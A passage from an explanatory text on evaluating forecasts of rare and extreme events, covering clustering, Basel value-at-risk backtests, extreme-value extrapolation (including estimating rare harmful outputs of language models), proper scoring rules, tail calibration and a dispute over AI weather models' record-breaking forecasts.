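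Clustering weakens the evidence more. A river that stays over its bank for three days counts as three floods, although only one storm caused them. If all the floods came in threes, the 27 floods would be 9 episodes, against 6 expected. The chance of 9 or more is about 15%, too high for the excess to be good evidence against the forecasts. The evidence against the top group remains after the same adjustment. Its 33 floods become 11 episodes in about 67 independent cases, and the interval widens to between 8% and 28%, still well below 40%.

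The effective sample size is the number of independent cases that would carry as much information as the correlated ones. If the cases fall into groups of m, and any two cases in a group have correlation ρ, then

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the 9,000 cases fall into groups of three with a correlation of 1 within each group, they are equivalent to 3,000 independent cases. With a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to 4,500. The relevant correlation is between the forecast errors (outcome minus forecast), because forecasts that rise and fall with each storm already account for some of the clustering.

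Analysts rarely know ρ, so they often count episodes, treating floods within a few days of each other as one. They can also use the block bootstrap, which draws whole weeks or storms at random from the real record to build thousands of artificial ones, then measures how much the result varies between them. Drawing single days would break up the clusters and make the result look too certain.

### The Basel backtest

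Bank supervisors run a test of this kind on a fixed schedule. A bank's 99% value at risk (VaR) is the daily loss that, according to its model, it should exceed on 1% of trading days. A day with a larger loss is an exception. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank capital, counts exceptions over 250 trading days, about a year. A correct model would produce 2.5 on average. Up to 4 exceptions put the bank in a green zone, 5 to 9 in an amber zone and 10 or more in a red zone, and the bank's capital requirement rises with the count.

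The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the binomial probabilities behind these limits:

| True exception rate | Green (0–4) | Amber (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A correct model leaves the green zone about 11% of the time, and a model with twice the proper exception rate stays in it about 44% of the time. These errors are common because 250 days is less than a third of the 800 needed according to the power calculation. Moving the limit makes one error less likely and the other more likely. If supervisors rejected every model with at least one exception, they would reject 91.9% of correct models. If they rejected only models with seven or more exceptions, they would accept 37.5% of models with a true exception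 rate of 3%. The Committee chose three zones because no single limit keeps both errors low.

The table assumes that days are independent, but exceptions cluster. *Evaluating Banks' Value-at-Risk Models during the COVID-19 Crisis* (2023), a book chapter, found that exceptions in the past ten business days helped to predict new ones, and did so more strongly during the crisis. If exceptions always came in groups of three, a model with the right long-run rate would leave the green zone about 20% of the time, and a model with double that rate would stay in it about half the time. Clustering is also a fault in a one-day forecast, because the exceptions of a model that made full use of the information available each evening would show no pattern.

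Abboud, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash*, counted 57 exceptions at nine systemically important banks in the first quarter of 2020, which included the March market crash. The banks averaged 6.3 exceptions each, when a correct model would have had about 0.6. The researchers, most of them Federal Reserve staff, then ran simple benchmark models on an equal mix of shares, government bonds and corporate bonds. The best benchmarks, which updated their volatility estimates daily, had 6 exceptions each, and the others had 9 or 11.

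Abboud and colleagues concluded that extraordinary markets, rather than poor models, had caused most of the exceptions. The comparison shows that the banks' models were no worse than simple alternatives, but all the models underestimated the chance of such losses, so it doesn't show that any of them were calibrated. The nine banks also don't count as nine separate tests, because the same crash hit them all.

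US regulators excluded every exception between 6 and 27 March 2020 from the count. Without relief, market risk capital requirements would have risen by about $3.3 billion, or 9%, when regulators reasonably wanted banks to keep lending. But the exclusion made the count a worse check on forecasts, because it removed the days that revealed most about how the models behave in a crisis.

The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, in the version effective since January 2023, keeps the three zones and multiplies part of the capital requirement by a factor that rises from 1.50 in the green zone to 2.00 in the red. It also sets limits for each trading desk. A desk must stop using its own model for capital if it has more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level, in 12 months. The limit of 12 is lenient, because a desk with a true exception rate of 5% instead of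 1% would pass that part of the test about 52% of the time, according to the Committee's binomial table.

National rules still differ from this standard. The US rule that Abboud and colleagues describe has the same limits but multipliers from 3.00 to 4.00. JP Morgan's multiplier rose to 3.5, the level for six exceptions, after a third successive cluster of exceptions, according to Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m*. US regulators proposed a replacement for the US rule in March 2026, and ISDA (2026), the derivatives industry's trade body, was still asking for changes to the proposal at the end of July. The British regulator, the PRA, plans to start its new rules for internal models on 1 January 2028. The European Commission has adopted changes to its version of the standard that will apply for three years from January 2027 unless the Parliament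 or the Council objects, according to The Brussels Times' *EU adjusts Basel III rules to prevent market distortions for European banks*.

### Finding more events

When there are too few events, the most obvious remedy is to pool records from several places. Ten gauges on similar rivers might supply ten times as many floods. Pooling assumes that the forecasts have the same calibration at every site. If the true rate is 0.1% at half the gauges and 0.3% at the others, a forecast of 0.2% at every gauge appears well calibrated in the pooled records, although it is wrong at each one. A compromise called partial pooling estimates a separate rate for each site but pulls it towards the group average, most strongly at sites with few events.

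Pooled sites also share weather, which is a problem for studies that count broken records across a whole map. If forecast errors at ten gauges have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, their effective sample size is only 2.7 independent gauges.

Weather centres extend the record by reforecasting. They run the current version of a model on dates from past decades, using only the data available on each date, and compare the results with what happened. Twenty years of daily reforecasts would give the town another 7,300 cases and, at the 1% base rate, 73 floods. That would narrow the interval for the top group considerably, but it would not be enough to detect the excess in the lowest group. If floods come in threes, that would take about 43,000 cases in that group alone, or some 130 years of daily forecasts.

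Checking a system with reforecasts assumes that the river still responds to rain as it did in the years they cover, and that the older observations are good enough to start the forecasts about as accurately as today's do. If the system learned from data, its developers must also have kept those years out of its training data, because otherwise the check would measure what the system has memorized instead of how well it forecasts.

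Simulation can produce as many events as computing time allows. A hydrologist could generate 10,000 years of artificial rain, run it through a model of the river and compare the system's forecasts with the simulated floods. This assumes that the simulator produces extreme floods as often as nature does and in the same circumstances, and flood records are too short to confirm that. If the forecast system uses the same river model as the simulator, they share that model's errors and the check cannot detect them.

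### Extrapolating to unseen rates

Extreme-value theory uses the shape of a distribution's tail to estimate the chance of events larger than any on record. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of a large sample's maximum approaches one of three families, whatever distribution the individual values follow. In one, the Gumbel family, the chance of exceeding a level falls by a constant factor each time the level rises by a fixed amount.

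Suppose the river exceeds 3.5 metres on 100 days out of 10,000 and 4.0 metres on 10 of them. The chance falls tenfold over that half-metre. A Gumbel tail continues the same rate of decline, giving 0.01% for 4.5 metres and 0.001% for 5.0 metres, a level the river has never reached. This estimate depends heavily on the 10 highest days. A count of 10 is compatible with a true average between 4.8 and 18.4, and extrapolating from those two values gives chances from 0.0001% to 0.006% for 5.0 metres, more than a fiftyfold range. Fitting a power law through the same two points instead would double the Gumbel estimate for 5.0 metres to 0.002%.

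The method assumes that the highest recorded values already lie in the tail, that the chosen family is right, and that the unseen events come from the same process as the recorded ones. A dam failure upstream, for example, would break the last assumption.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applied the theory to AI language models. A model may answer billions of queries after a safety test on a few hundred. Each query has some probability p of producing an unwanted behaviour, such as giving dangerous chemical instructions. The researchers estimated p for every test query and used these estimates to forecast the highest p among a much larger number of queries.

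They first convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. If the scores have a Gumbel tail, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is a straight line:

log(share above ψ) = aψ + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set. To forecast the worst of n queries, they set the share to 1/n, solve for the score ψ, and convert it back into a probability.

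Suppose 1 test query in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁶, and 1 in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, and on this line it does so with every tenfold increase in queries. The worst of 10,000 queries should therefore have an exponent of about 2.7, or a p of 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 an exponent of about 1.8, or a p of 1.7%. With enough queries in use, a behaviour that a small test would almost certainly miss becomes likely.

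Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to test forecasts for up to 90,000 queries, and for up to 500,000 in one experiment. They compared their method, which uses only the top ten scores, with a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores. The errors below are average distances in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

| Quantity forecast | Gumbel tail | Log-normal |
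|---|---|---|
| Misuse: highest p among the queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: share of queries with p above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one bad answer in total | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Harmful choices in multiple-choice tests: highest p | 0.06 | 0.12 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, but 72% of the forecasts of the highest misuse probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Increasing the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000 reduced the average error from 2.0 to 1.3. The Gumbel method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time and the log-normal method's 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too low give developers false reassurance. When forecasting the share of queries above a threshold, the log-normal method's errors grew from 3.3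 to 4.0 as the sample grew.

In these experiments, the test queries and the later ones came from the same source, so the results don't show what happens when users change their behaviour. Most of the misuse forecasts also covered only the probability of one specific answer, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out other harmful answers. Measuring the probability of any harmful answer by asking the same question thousands of times takes a lot of compute.

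In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They sampled answers from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. A harmful answer that is 1,000 times as likely under the altered model therefore counts as one-thousandth of an answer. The weighted average estimates the original model's rate without bias, provided the altered model can produce every answer the original can.

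If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times, 500 ordinary answers have only a 5% chance of including at least one. Angell and colleagues could estimate rates of about that size from 500 weighted answers, and they generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting. Their reference figures, which came from 10,000 ordinary answers per query, were also uncertain, since 10 harmful answers in 10,000 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%. The method also requires access to the model's internal workings and a second model that correctly judges which answers are harmful.

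Other researchers are trying to avoid using the altered model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and repeatedly shift sampling effort towards unfinished answers that seem likely to end in the rare event. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts sampling methods from statistical physics.

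Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to forecast the worst case among unseen queries, and the forecasts were accurate. But they randomly split 25 rewordings of each of 309 questions, using 30% for fitting and 70% for testing, so rewordings of the same question would have been in both sets. That makes the test easier than one on new questions, and the effective sample is smaller than the total of 7,725 queries. The estimated chance of a harmful answer can also depend heavily on the exact wording. For one question, it was about one in a million as first written and 19% in the worst of the 25 rewordings, none of which was an attempt to get around the model's safeguards.

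## Choosing scores for rare events

An unsuitable score can favour the worse forecast however long the record is. The flood system did worse than a constant forecast of 1% on the Brier score but better on the logarithmic score. Both scores are proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the true probability. Some common ways of judging forecasts of rare events are not proper.

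### The forecaster's dilemma

Judging forecasters only on the disasters that happened can favor those who exaggerate the risk. People may do this when they ask, after a disaster, whether anyone predicted it. Suppose the true probability of a flood is 1% every day, and one forecaster always says 1% while another always says 50%. On days with a flood, the first forecaster's Brier score is (0.01 − 1)² = 0.98 and the second's is (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25, which looks far better because lower scores are better. Over all days, the first forecaster scores 0.0099 on average and the second scores 0.25, about 25 times as bad.

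If people judge a forecaster only on the floods that happen, the forecaster does best by always saying 100%, because nobody counts the false alarms. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) named this problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. One of their examples is the 2009 earthquake at L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people. A court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison each for failing to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

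Lerch and colleagues also simulated 10,000 outcomes from a bell curve whose centre changed from case to case. One forecaster knew the centre and issued the correct curve. Another issued the outcomes' long-run distribution every time. A third, the "extremist", knew the centre but added 2.5 times the outcomes' long-run standard deviation to it. The table gives their average CRPS (lower is better).

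| Forecaster | All cases | Only the highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct curve | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Long-run distribution | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The logarithmic score produced the same reversal. The reversal did not occur when the centre explained most of the variation in the outcomes, because the honest forecasts were already close to the extremes. The dilemma is worst for events that are hard to predict, as most rare events are.

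The flood system is another example. Replacing its three forecasts with the observed flood frequencies improves its Brier score over all cases but worsens it from 0.75 to 0.86 on the 100 flood days. The new forecasts average only 7.5% on those days, which looks like a failure to anyone who examines only the floods. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) warns that sorting cases by outcome is enough to make even calibrated forecasts look bad. Sorting them by forecast, as in a reliability table, avoids this problem.

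Giving extra weight to the cases with an event causes a milder form of the problem. If each flood counts ten times as much as each dry day, the best forecast for a true probability of 1% is

(10 × 0.01) / (10 × 0.01 + 0.99) = 9.2%

Multiplying a proper score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome y generally makes it improper. If the true density of y is g(y), the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting a density proportional to w(y)g(y) instead of g(y).

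### Binned calibration error

Machine-learning papers often report the expected calibration error (ECE). If n of the N cases fall in a bin, p is their average forecast and f is the frequency of the event among them, then

ECE = Σ (n/N) |f − p|

where the sum runs over the bins. With one bin for each of its three forecasts, the flood system has an ECE of 0.0056. A constant forecast of the base rate gets a perfect ECE of zero, as *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) points out.

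The bins cause a more serious problem for rare events. With ten equal bins, all forecasts from 0% to 10% share one bin, which would hold 9,800 of the flood system's 10,000 cases. Suppose another system forecasts 0.1% on half of all days and 1.9% on the other half, but floods follow 1.9% of the low forecasts and 0.1% of the high ones. The average forecast in the bin and the flood rate are both 1%, so the ECE is zero. Separate bins for the two forecasts would raise it to 0.018. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) similarly notes that one wildly wrong forecast may hardly change the ECE, because the ECE uses averages within bins.

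Even with narrower bins, the ECE can be small when forecasts are wrong by a large factor. If every forecast is 0.1% and the true rate is 1%, the forecasts are too low by a factor of ten, but the ECE is only 0.009. The model in the undersampling experiment had a similar ECE, 0.008, before its developers balanced the data. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists this problem of scale among the measure's faults.

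The same review notes that the ECE tends to fall as the test set grows, even if the model's calibration stays the same. Chance pushes the observed frequency above or below the forecast, and the ECE uses the absolute difference, so gaps in either direction count as error. A perfectly calibrated forecast of 1% has an average ECE of about 0.007 in 100 cases and 0.0008 in 10,000. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) adds that the bias depends strongly on the number of bins, so ECE values from papers with different bins or sample sizes are hard to compare.

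*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) points out that no method, however sophisticated, can consistently estimate the true calibration error without assumptions. A system that issues continuous probabilities may never give the same one twice, so analysts have to assume that cases with similar forecasts have similar event rates.

Some researchers report the largest gap in any bin, called the maximum calibration error, because an average can hide a large gap in one bin. But if a bin contains a single forecast of 90% and the event doesn't happen, the maximum error is at least 0.9. *Socrates Loss* (2026) leaves the measure out because sparse bins and rare events make it unstable.

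For rare events, it is more useful to make the bins narrow at low probabilities and divide the observed number of events in each bin by the number forecast. The flood system's three ratios are 1.5, 1.0 and 0.41. A binomial interval for each ratio shows how much of its difference from 1 could be due to chance.

### Brier and logarithmic scores

Proper scores also differ in how heavily they penalise particular errors. Let q be the true probability and p the forecast. The expected penalty for the error is the average score from reporting p minus the average score from reporting q:

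Brier penalty = (p − q)²

Logarithmic penalty = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The logarithms here are natural. The Brier penalty depends only on the difference between the two probabilities, while the logarithmic penalty also depends on their ratio, which can be large even when both probabilities are small.

| True probability | Forecast | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
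| 1% | 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.0141 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.000081 | 0.0067 |
| 50% | 50.9% | 0.000081 | 0.00016 |

The Brier score gives the same expected penalty for forecasting 0.1% when the true risk is 1%, forecasting 1% when it is 0.1%, and confusing 50% with 50.9%. The logarithmic score penalises the first error, which understates the risk, about twice as much as the second and almost 90 times as much as the third. An insurer would probably prefer the logarithmic score here, because a premium set for a 0.1% risk brings in a tenth of what a 1% risk requires.

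Because of this difference, correcting the flood system's lowest forecasts from 0.2% to 0.3% hardly changes the Brier score but lowers the logarithmic score by about 0.4%. The logarithmic score also rewards the system more than the Brier score does for raising its forecast to 5% or 40% before 73 of the 100 floods. That reward outweighs the penalty for its false alarms, so the system beats the constant forecast on the logarithmic score.

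The drawback of the logarithmic score is that a single case can change it a lot. If a forecaster says 0% and the event happens, the penalty is infinite. Raw ensemble frequencies are often 0%, so they need smoothing before anyone can use the score. Even a forecast of one in a million adds 13.8 to the total if a flood follows, compared with a total of about 460 for the flood system's 10,000 forecasts. Some people consider this penalty excessive, while others think a forecaster who was that wrong deserves it. Reporting both scores shows whether the conclusion depends on which one is used.

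### Scores for the size of an extreme

A town that expects a flood also needs to know how high the water will rise. The CRPS assesses this by comparing the whole predictive distribution with the outcome. If F(z) is the forecast probability of an outcome at or below z, and y is the outcome, then

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

The term 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome is at most z and 0 otherwise. The expression inside the integral is the Brier score for the event "the outcome is at most z", so the CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. It has the same unit as the outcome, such as metres or degrees.

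For an ensemble with M members x₁ to x_M, an estimate called the fair CRPS is

(1/M) Σ |xⱼ − y| − (1/(2M(M − 1))) Σ |xⱼ − xₖ|

where the second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different members. This is the average distance from the members to the outcome minus half the average distance between members. With members at 40, 41 and 42 °C and an outcome of 43 °C, it is 2 − 0.67 = 1.33 °C. The divisor M(M − 1) corrects for the number of members, so that a small ensemble can compete fairly with a large one.

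Ordinary days dominate an average CRPS. The threshold-weighted CRPS puts the emphasis on extremes by adding a weight inside the integral:

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

To assess extremes above a value r, analysts commonly set the weight w(z) to 1 for thresholds z at or above r and to 0 for those below it. Because the weight applies to thresholds and the analyst chooses it before seeing the outcome, every case stays in the average and the score remains proper.

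*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a temperature forecast in the form of a bell curve with a mean of 41 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C. The existing record is 40 °C, so the forecast chance of a new record is 84%. If the temperature reaches 43 °C, the CRPS is 1.453 °C and the threshold-weighted version is 1.446 °C, almost the same because little of the error lies below the record. If the temperature reaches only 38 °C, the CRPS is 2.44 °C and the threshold-weighted version is 0.60 °C. That 0.60 °C is the penalty for a false alarm, and it would be the same for any outcome at or below 40 °C.

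An equivalent method is to raise every value below 40 °C to 40 °C, in both the forecast and the outcome, and then calculate the ordinary CRPS. In this example, this moves 16% of the forecast probability to 40 °C.

Suppose a rival issues a cooler forecast with a mean of 39 °C and the same standard deviation.

| Forecast mean | twCRPS if the outcome is 43 °C | twCRPS if the outcome is 38 °C |
|---|---|---|
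| 41 °C | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| 39 °C | 2.84 | 0.01 |

The hotter forecast always scores better if you score only the new records. If 43 °C and 38 °C are the only possible outcomes, the hotter forecast gets the better threshold-weighted score over all cases only when 43 °C occurs more than about 30% of the time.

The threshold-weighted CRPS restored the correct order in the simulation by Lerch and colleagues. For values above the level that 5% of outcomes exceeded, the correct curve scored 0.018, the long-run distribution 0.019 and the extremist 0.575. The first two are much closer together than on the ordinary CRPS, where the long-run distribution scored 24% worse than the correct curve, so telling them apart on the weighted score could take a lot of data.

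Weighting a score does not necessarily make a test for faulty tails more powerful. Lerch and colleagues compared a true bell curve with a heavier-tailed distribution that had the same mean and variance. When the threshold was far out in the tail, tests using the unweighted logarithmic score detected the wrong distribution much more often than tests using weighted scores. This is because the most powerful test between two fully specified distributions uses the ratio of their likelihoods (the Neyman–Pearson lemma), and the logarithm of that ratio is the difference between their total logarithmic scores. The lemma applies only when one of the two forecasts is exactly right, which seldom happens outside simulations.

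The threshold-weighted CRPS also falls automatically as the threshold rises, because the integral covers a smaller range. A lower value at 42 °C than at 40 °C is therefore not evidence of better skill, and analysts should compare systems at the same threshold. Forecasts that differ only below the threshold get the same score, so analysts should report the ordinary CRPS as well. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that weather models ranked differently when scored on all cases than when scored only on extremes, as did Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*

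### Tail calibration

A score ranks forecasts but doesn't show whether the best one is reliable. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) presents a two-part check for extremes, covering how often outcomes exceed a high threshold t and by how much.

The first part is the occurrence ratio:

occurrence ratio = (number of outcomes above t) / (sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t)

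A ratio above 1 means the forecasts understated the chance of an extreme, and a ratio below 1 means they overstated it. The flood system's forecasts implied 138 floods and 100 occurred, so its ratio is 0.72. The Basel count of exceptions is the same kind of comparison, and the nine banks' ratio in early 2020 was about 10. The definition is worth checking in each paper, because Van Velthoven and colleagues divide the forecast frequency by the observed one.

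The second part applies the probability integral transform (PIT) only to the outcomes above the threshold:

excess PIT = (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

This is the forecast probability that an outcome known to exceed t would be no higher than y. In the temperature example with an outcome of 43 °C, it is (0.977 − 0.159)/(1 − 0.159) = 0.97, so the forecast implied that only 3% of new records would be higher than this one. Over many exceedances, the values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If too many are close to 1, the extremes are larger than the forecasts implied and the forecast tail is too light.

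Neither the occurrence ratio nor the excess PIT values are enough alone. If a forecaster makes every probability above the threshold ten times too high, the shape of the tail stays the same, so the excess PIT values still look perfect and only the occurrence ratio, at 0.1, shows the error. The occurrence ratio can miss an error when a forecaster issues the right collection of distributions but assigns them to the wrong weeks. The total number of exceedances still matches the forecasts, but the highest peaks come in the weeks with the most dangerous conditions, for which this forecaster has usually issued a milder distribution, so the excess PIT values pile up near 1.

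Allen and colleagues combine the two parts in one graph. For each value u between 0 and 1, they count the exceedances with an excess PIT of at most u and divide by the number of exceedances forecast. Tail-calibrated forecasts give a curve close to the diagonal. Their definition requires this agreement as the threshold approaches the highest possible outcome. Wessel and colleagues define tail calibration at a fixed threshold, which any check on real data has to use. A higher threshold gets closer to the true extremes but leaves fewer events to check.

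The researchers applied the check to one-day rain forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe, using 81,548 pairs of forecasts and observations from 2017 and 2018. They corrected the ECMWF ensemble with two statistical models, one assuming a logistic distribution and the other a generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution, a family with a more flexible tail. A forecaster choosing by CRPS would pick the logistic forecasts, which scored about 1% better, but their tails were much too light. The GEV forecasts were well calibrated overall and in the tail.

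Formal tests qualified that verdict. At 5 mm of rain, the GEV forecasts failed the test of the excess PIT values but passed the test of the occurrence ratio. At 15 mm, they passed the excess PIT test (p = 0.83) but narrowly failed the occurrence ratio test (p = 0.04). The tests treated the cases as independent, but neighbouring stations often get rain from the same storm, so the evidence against the forecasts is probably weaker than these p-values suggest. The logistic forecasts failed both tests at 10 and 15 mm, with p-values of effectively zero.

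A forecast can pass the check without being informative, as the correct long-run distribution does. Errors can also cancel out. The flood system's lowest forecasts were too low, but its ratio of 0.72 does not show this. Allen and colleagues therefore suggest repeating the check within groups of similar cases, such as by season or weather type, although each group will contain fewer extremes.

### Why average scores cannot certify a tail

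In the rain study, the forecasts with the better CRPS had the worse tail, and no other proper score can rule out such a mismatch. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that under any proper score, a forecast can have a heavier tail than the true distribution and still have an expected score arbitrarily close to the best possible. This includes the threshold-weighted CRPS, for which other researchers had already shown the result.

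The proof mixes two distributions. Let G be the true distribution and H one with a heavier tail. A forecaster issues λH + (1 − λ)G, where λ is a small number. If S(A, B) is the expected score of forecast A when outcomes follow distribution B, then for any proper score

S(λH + (1 − λ)G, G) − S(G, G) ≤ (λ/(1 − λ)) × (S(G, H) − S(H, H))

The last bracket doesn't depend on λ, so the right-hand side shrinks to zero as λ does. But the mixture keeps its heavy tail however small λ is, because the probabilities under G fall faster than those under H, so H dominates at high enough levels. If the river can never exceed 5 metres under G but can reach 10 under H, it can also reach 10 metres under the mixture, even if λ is a billionth.

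Suppose the true chance of a peak above 6 metres is one in ten million per day, and a forecaster moves one part in 100,000 of the probability to peaks of around 8 metres. The forecast now makes a peak above 6 metres about 100 times as likely as it really is, but the expected CRPS worsens by less than a billionth of a metre and the expected logarithmic score by at most 0.00001. The CRPS penalty is the same if the forecast and true distributions are swapped, so a forecaster who ignored a real one-in-100,000 daily chance of a dam failure would be penalised just as little. A record of 10,000 days would have only about a 10% chance of containing such a failure.

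Using several scores together has the same problem. Allen and colleagues proved that any set of proper scores that could always distinguish the true distribution from every heavier-tailed forecast would have no upper limit on its penalties for too light a tail. Someone using such a set might detect that a tail was wrong, but could not tell which of two imperfect forecasts was closer to the truth.

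The theorem concerns behaviour in the limit, such as the rate at which a tail decays. The town can still score the probability that the river tops its 3.5-metre bank. Brehmer and Strokorb note that high quantiles are easier to score than the limit, and that expected shortfall (the average loss beyond the value at risk) is too, if it is scored together with the value at risk. The small number of recorded extremes still limits both scores and tail calibration checks. Beyond the highest recorded extreme, forecasters depend on assumptions about the shape of the tail.

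### Matching the score to the question

| Question | Score or check | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Do events happen as often as each forecast implies? | Ratio of observed to forecast events in narrow bins | Errors that cancel within a bin; bins with few events |
| Which system gives better probabilities overall? | Brier score | Large relative errors in small probabilities |
| Which system gives better small probabilities? | Logarithmic score | One surprise can dominate the result; unusable if an event follows a forecast of 0% |
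| Which system gives the better distribution overall? | CRPS | Faults in the tail, because ordinary cases dominate |
| Which system gives the better distribution above a threshold? | Threshold-weighted CRPS over all cases | Everything below the threshold; whether the better system is calibrated |
| Do extremes happen as often as forecast? | Occurrence ratio | Errors that cancel between cases; the size of the extremes |
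| Are the extremes as large as forecast? | PIT of the exceedances | How often extremes happen |
| How did the forecasts look when an extreme happened? | Average error on those cases, for description only | False alarms, so it rewards exaggeration |
| Is the tail right beyond the highest outcome on record? | No score can establish this | Depends on the assumed shape of the tail |

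## A disputed case: AI weather models and record-breaking extremes

Neural networks trained on past weather now beat physics-based models on many average scores, and some weather centres already use them. It is harder to establish whether they can forecast weather more extreme than anything in their training data. In April 2026, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues concluded in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* that the leading AI models are worse at this than a physics-based model. Three preprints from October 2026, one of them co-authored by Zhang, challenge or qualify that conclusion.

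### The April study

The April study compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the single high-resolution forecast from ECMWF's physics-based model. All four give one value for each place and time, not a probability. The records came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a weather model. The AI models were also trained on ERA5.

The record for each calendar month and each land grid cell outside Antarctica was the highest or lowest value in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. Every later value beyond it counted as a new record. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. The data covered 244,450 grid cells at two times a day, so about one case in 1,100 was a heat record.

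These samples contain fewer independent events than their size suggests, because one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells for several days. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with only the largest exceedance per month in each cell and got the same ranking. This restriction removes most of the repetition over time, but neighbouring cells are still counted separately.

Across all cases, GraphCast and Fuxi forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models generally forecast wind better. For record-breaking events, HRES had smaller errors for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest in the first few days. The AI models forecast too few records, and their forecasts were too cool for record heat, too warm for record cold and too weak for record winds.

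The AI models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. The researchers described this as a soft cap, as if the forecasts could hardly exceed the most extreme local value in the training data. HRES tended to underestimate heat and wind records only mildly, and its error for cold records was nearly constant. The researchers attributed the difference to AI models interpolating between past weather patterns, while the equations in a physics-based model are not bounded by past records.

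If forecasts underestimate extremes, warnings may come too late or not at all, according to *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026), a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, where Zhang works. Zhang advised against relying solely on AI for high-risk uses, and the team recommended running both AI and physics-based models.

Choosing cases by their outcome can reward exaggerated forecasts, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma, so Zhang and colleagues made two further checks. First, they varied the level at which a forecast counted as predicting a record, and HRES had a better trade-off between missed records and false alarms at every level. Second, they selected cases by the forecasts, keeping only those in which HRES and an operational version of GraphCast both predicted a record, and HRES still had smaller errors. The second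 check doesn't reward exaggeration, but it leaves out every record that either model failed to forecast.

### Averages and single runs

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, by researchers mostly at Leipzig University, objects that the April study compared two different kinds of forecast. HRES forecasts one possible course of the weather, while an AI model trained to minimise squared error forecasts an average of the possible courses, which is less extreme. The researchers found that HRES also had a much lower error on heat records than the average of ECMWF's ensemble. That average comes from a physics-based model, so its larger error can't be due to a cap learned from training data.

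Van Velthoven and colleagues show mathematically that errors can grow with the size of the extreme even when the forecasts are ideal. Suppose the true distribution of tomorrow's temperature is a bell curve with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C, and a perfect forecaster always forecasts the mean. Across all such days, the errors average zero. But the forecast is too low by an average of 1.5 °C on days that turn out hotter than 39 °C, 2.4 °C on days above 40 °C, and 3.3 °C on days above 41 °C. The shortfall grows almost linearly, as it did in the April study, even though this forecaster has no cap on the temperatures it can predict.

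This argument accounts for the pattern in the AI models' errors, but it does not explain why HRES did better. A single run drawn at random from a correct ensemble has the same mean as the ensemble and contains no extra information about the outcome. On the selected days it would also be 1.5, 2.4 or 3.3 °C too low on average, and its typical error would be larger than that of the ensemble average. It would be above the ensemble average about half the time, whereas HRES was above it for more than 80% of heat records. HRES must therefore have had better information, a tendency to forecast extremes too often, or a closer match to the data used as the truth. The October papers contain evidence for the last two.

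### Changing the verification reference

The verification reference is the dataset researchers treat as the truth when they score forecasts. ERA5 has a resolution of about 31 km and uses one fixed version of ECMWF's model. The main alternative, HRES-fc0, is the state of the atmosphere at the start of each HRES forecast. It has a resolution of about 9 km and comes from newer versions of the model. Both are estimates that differ from what a thermometer would show.

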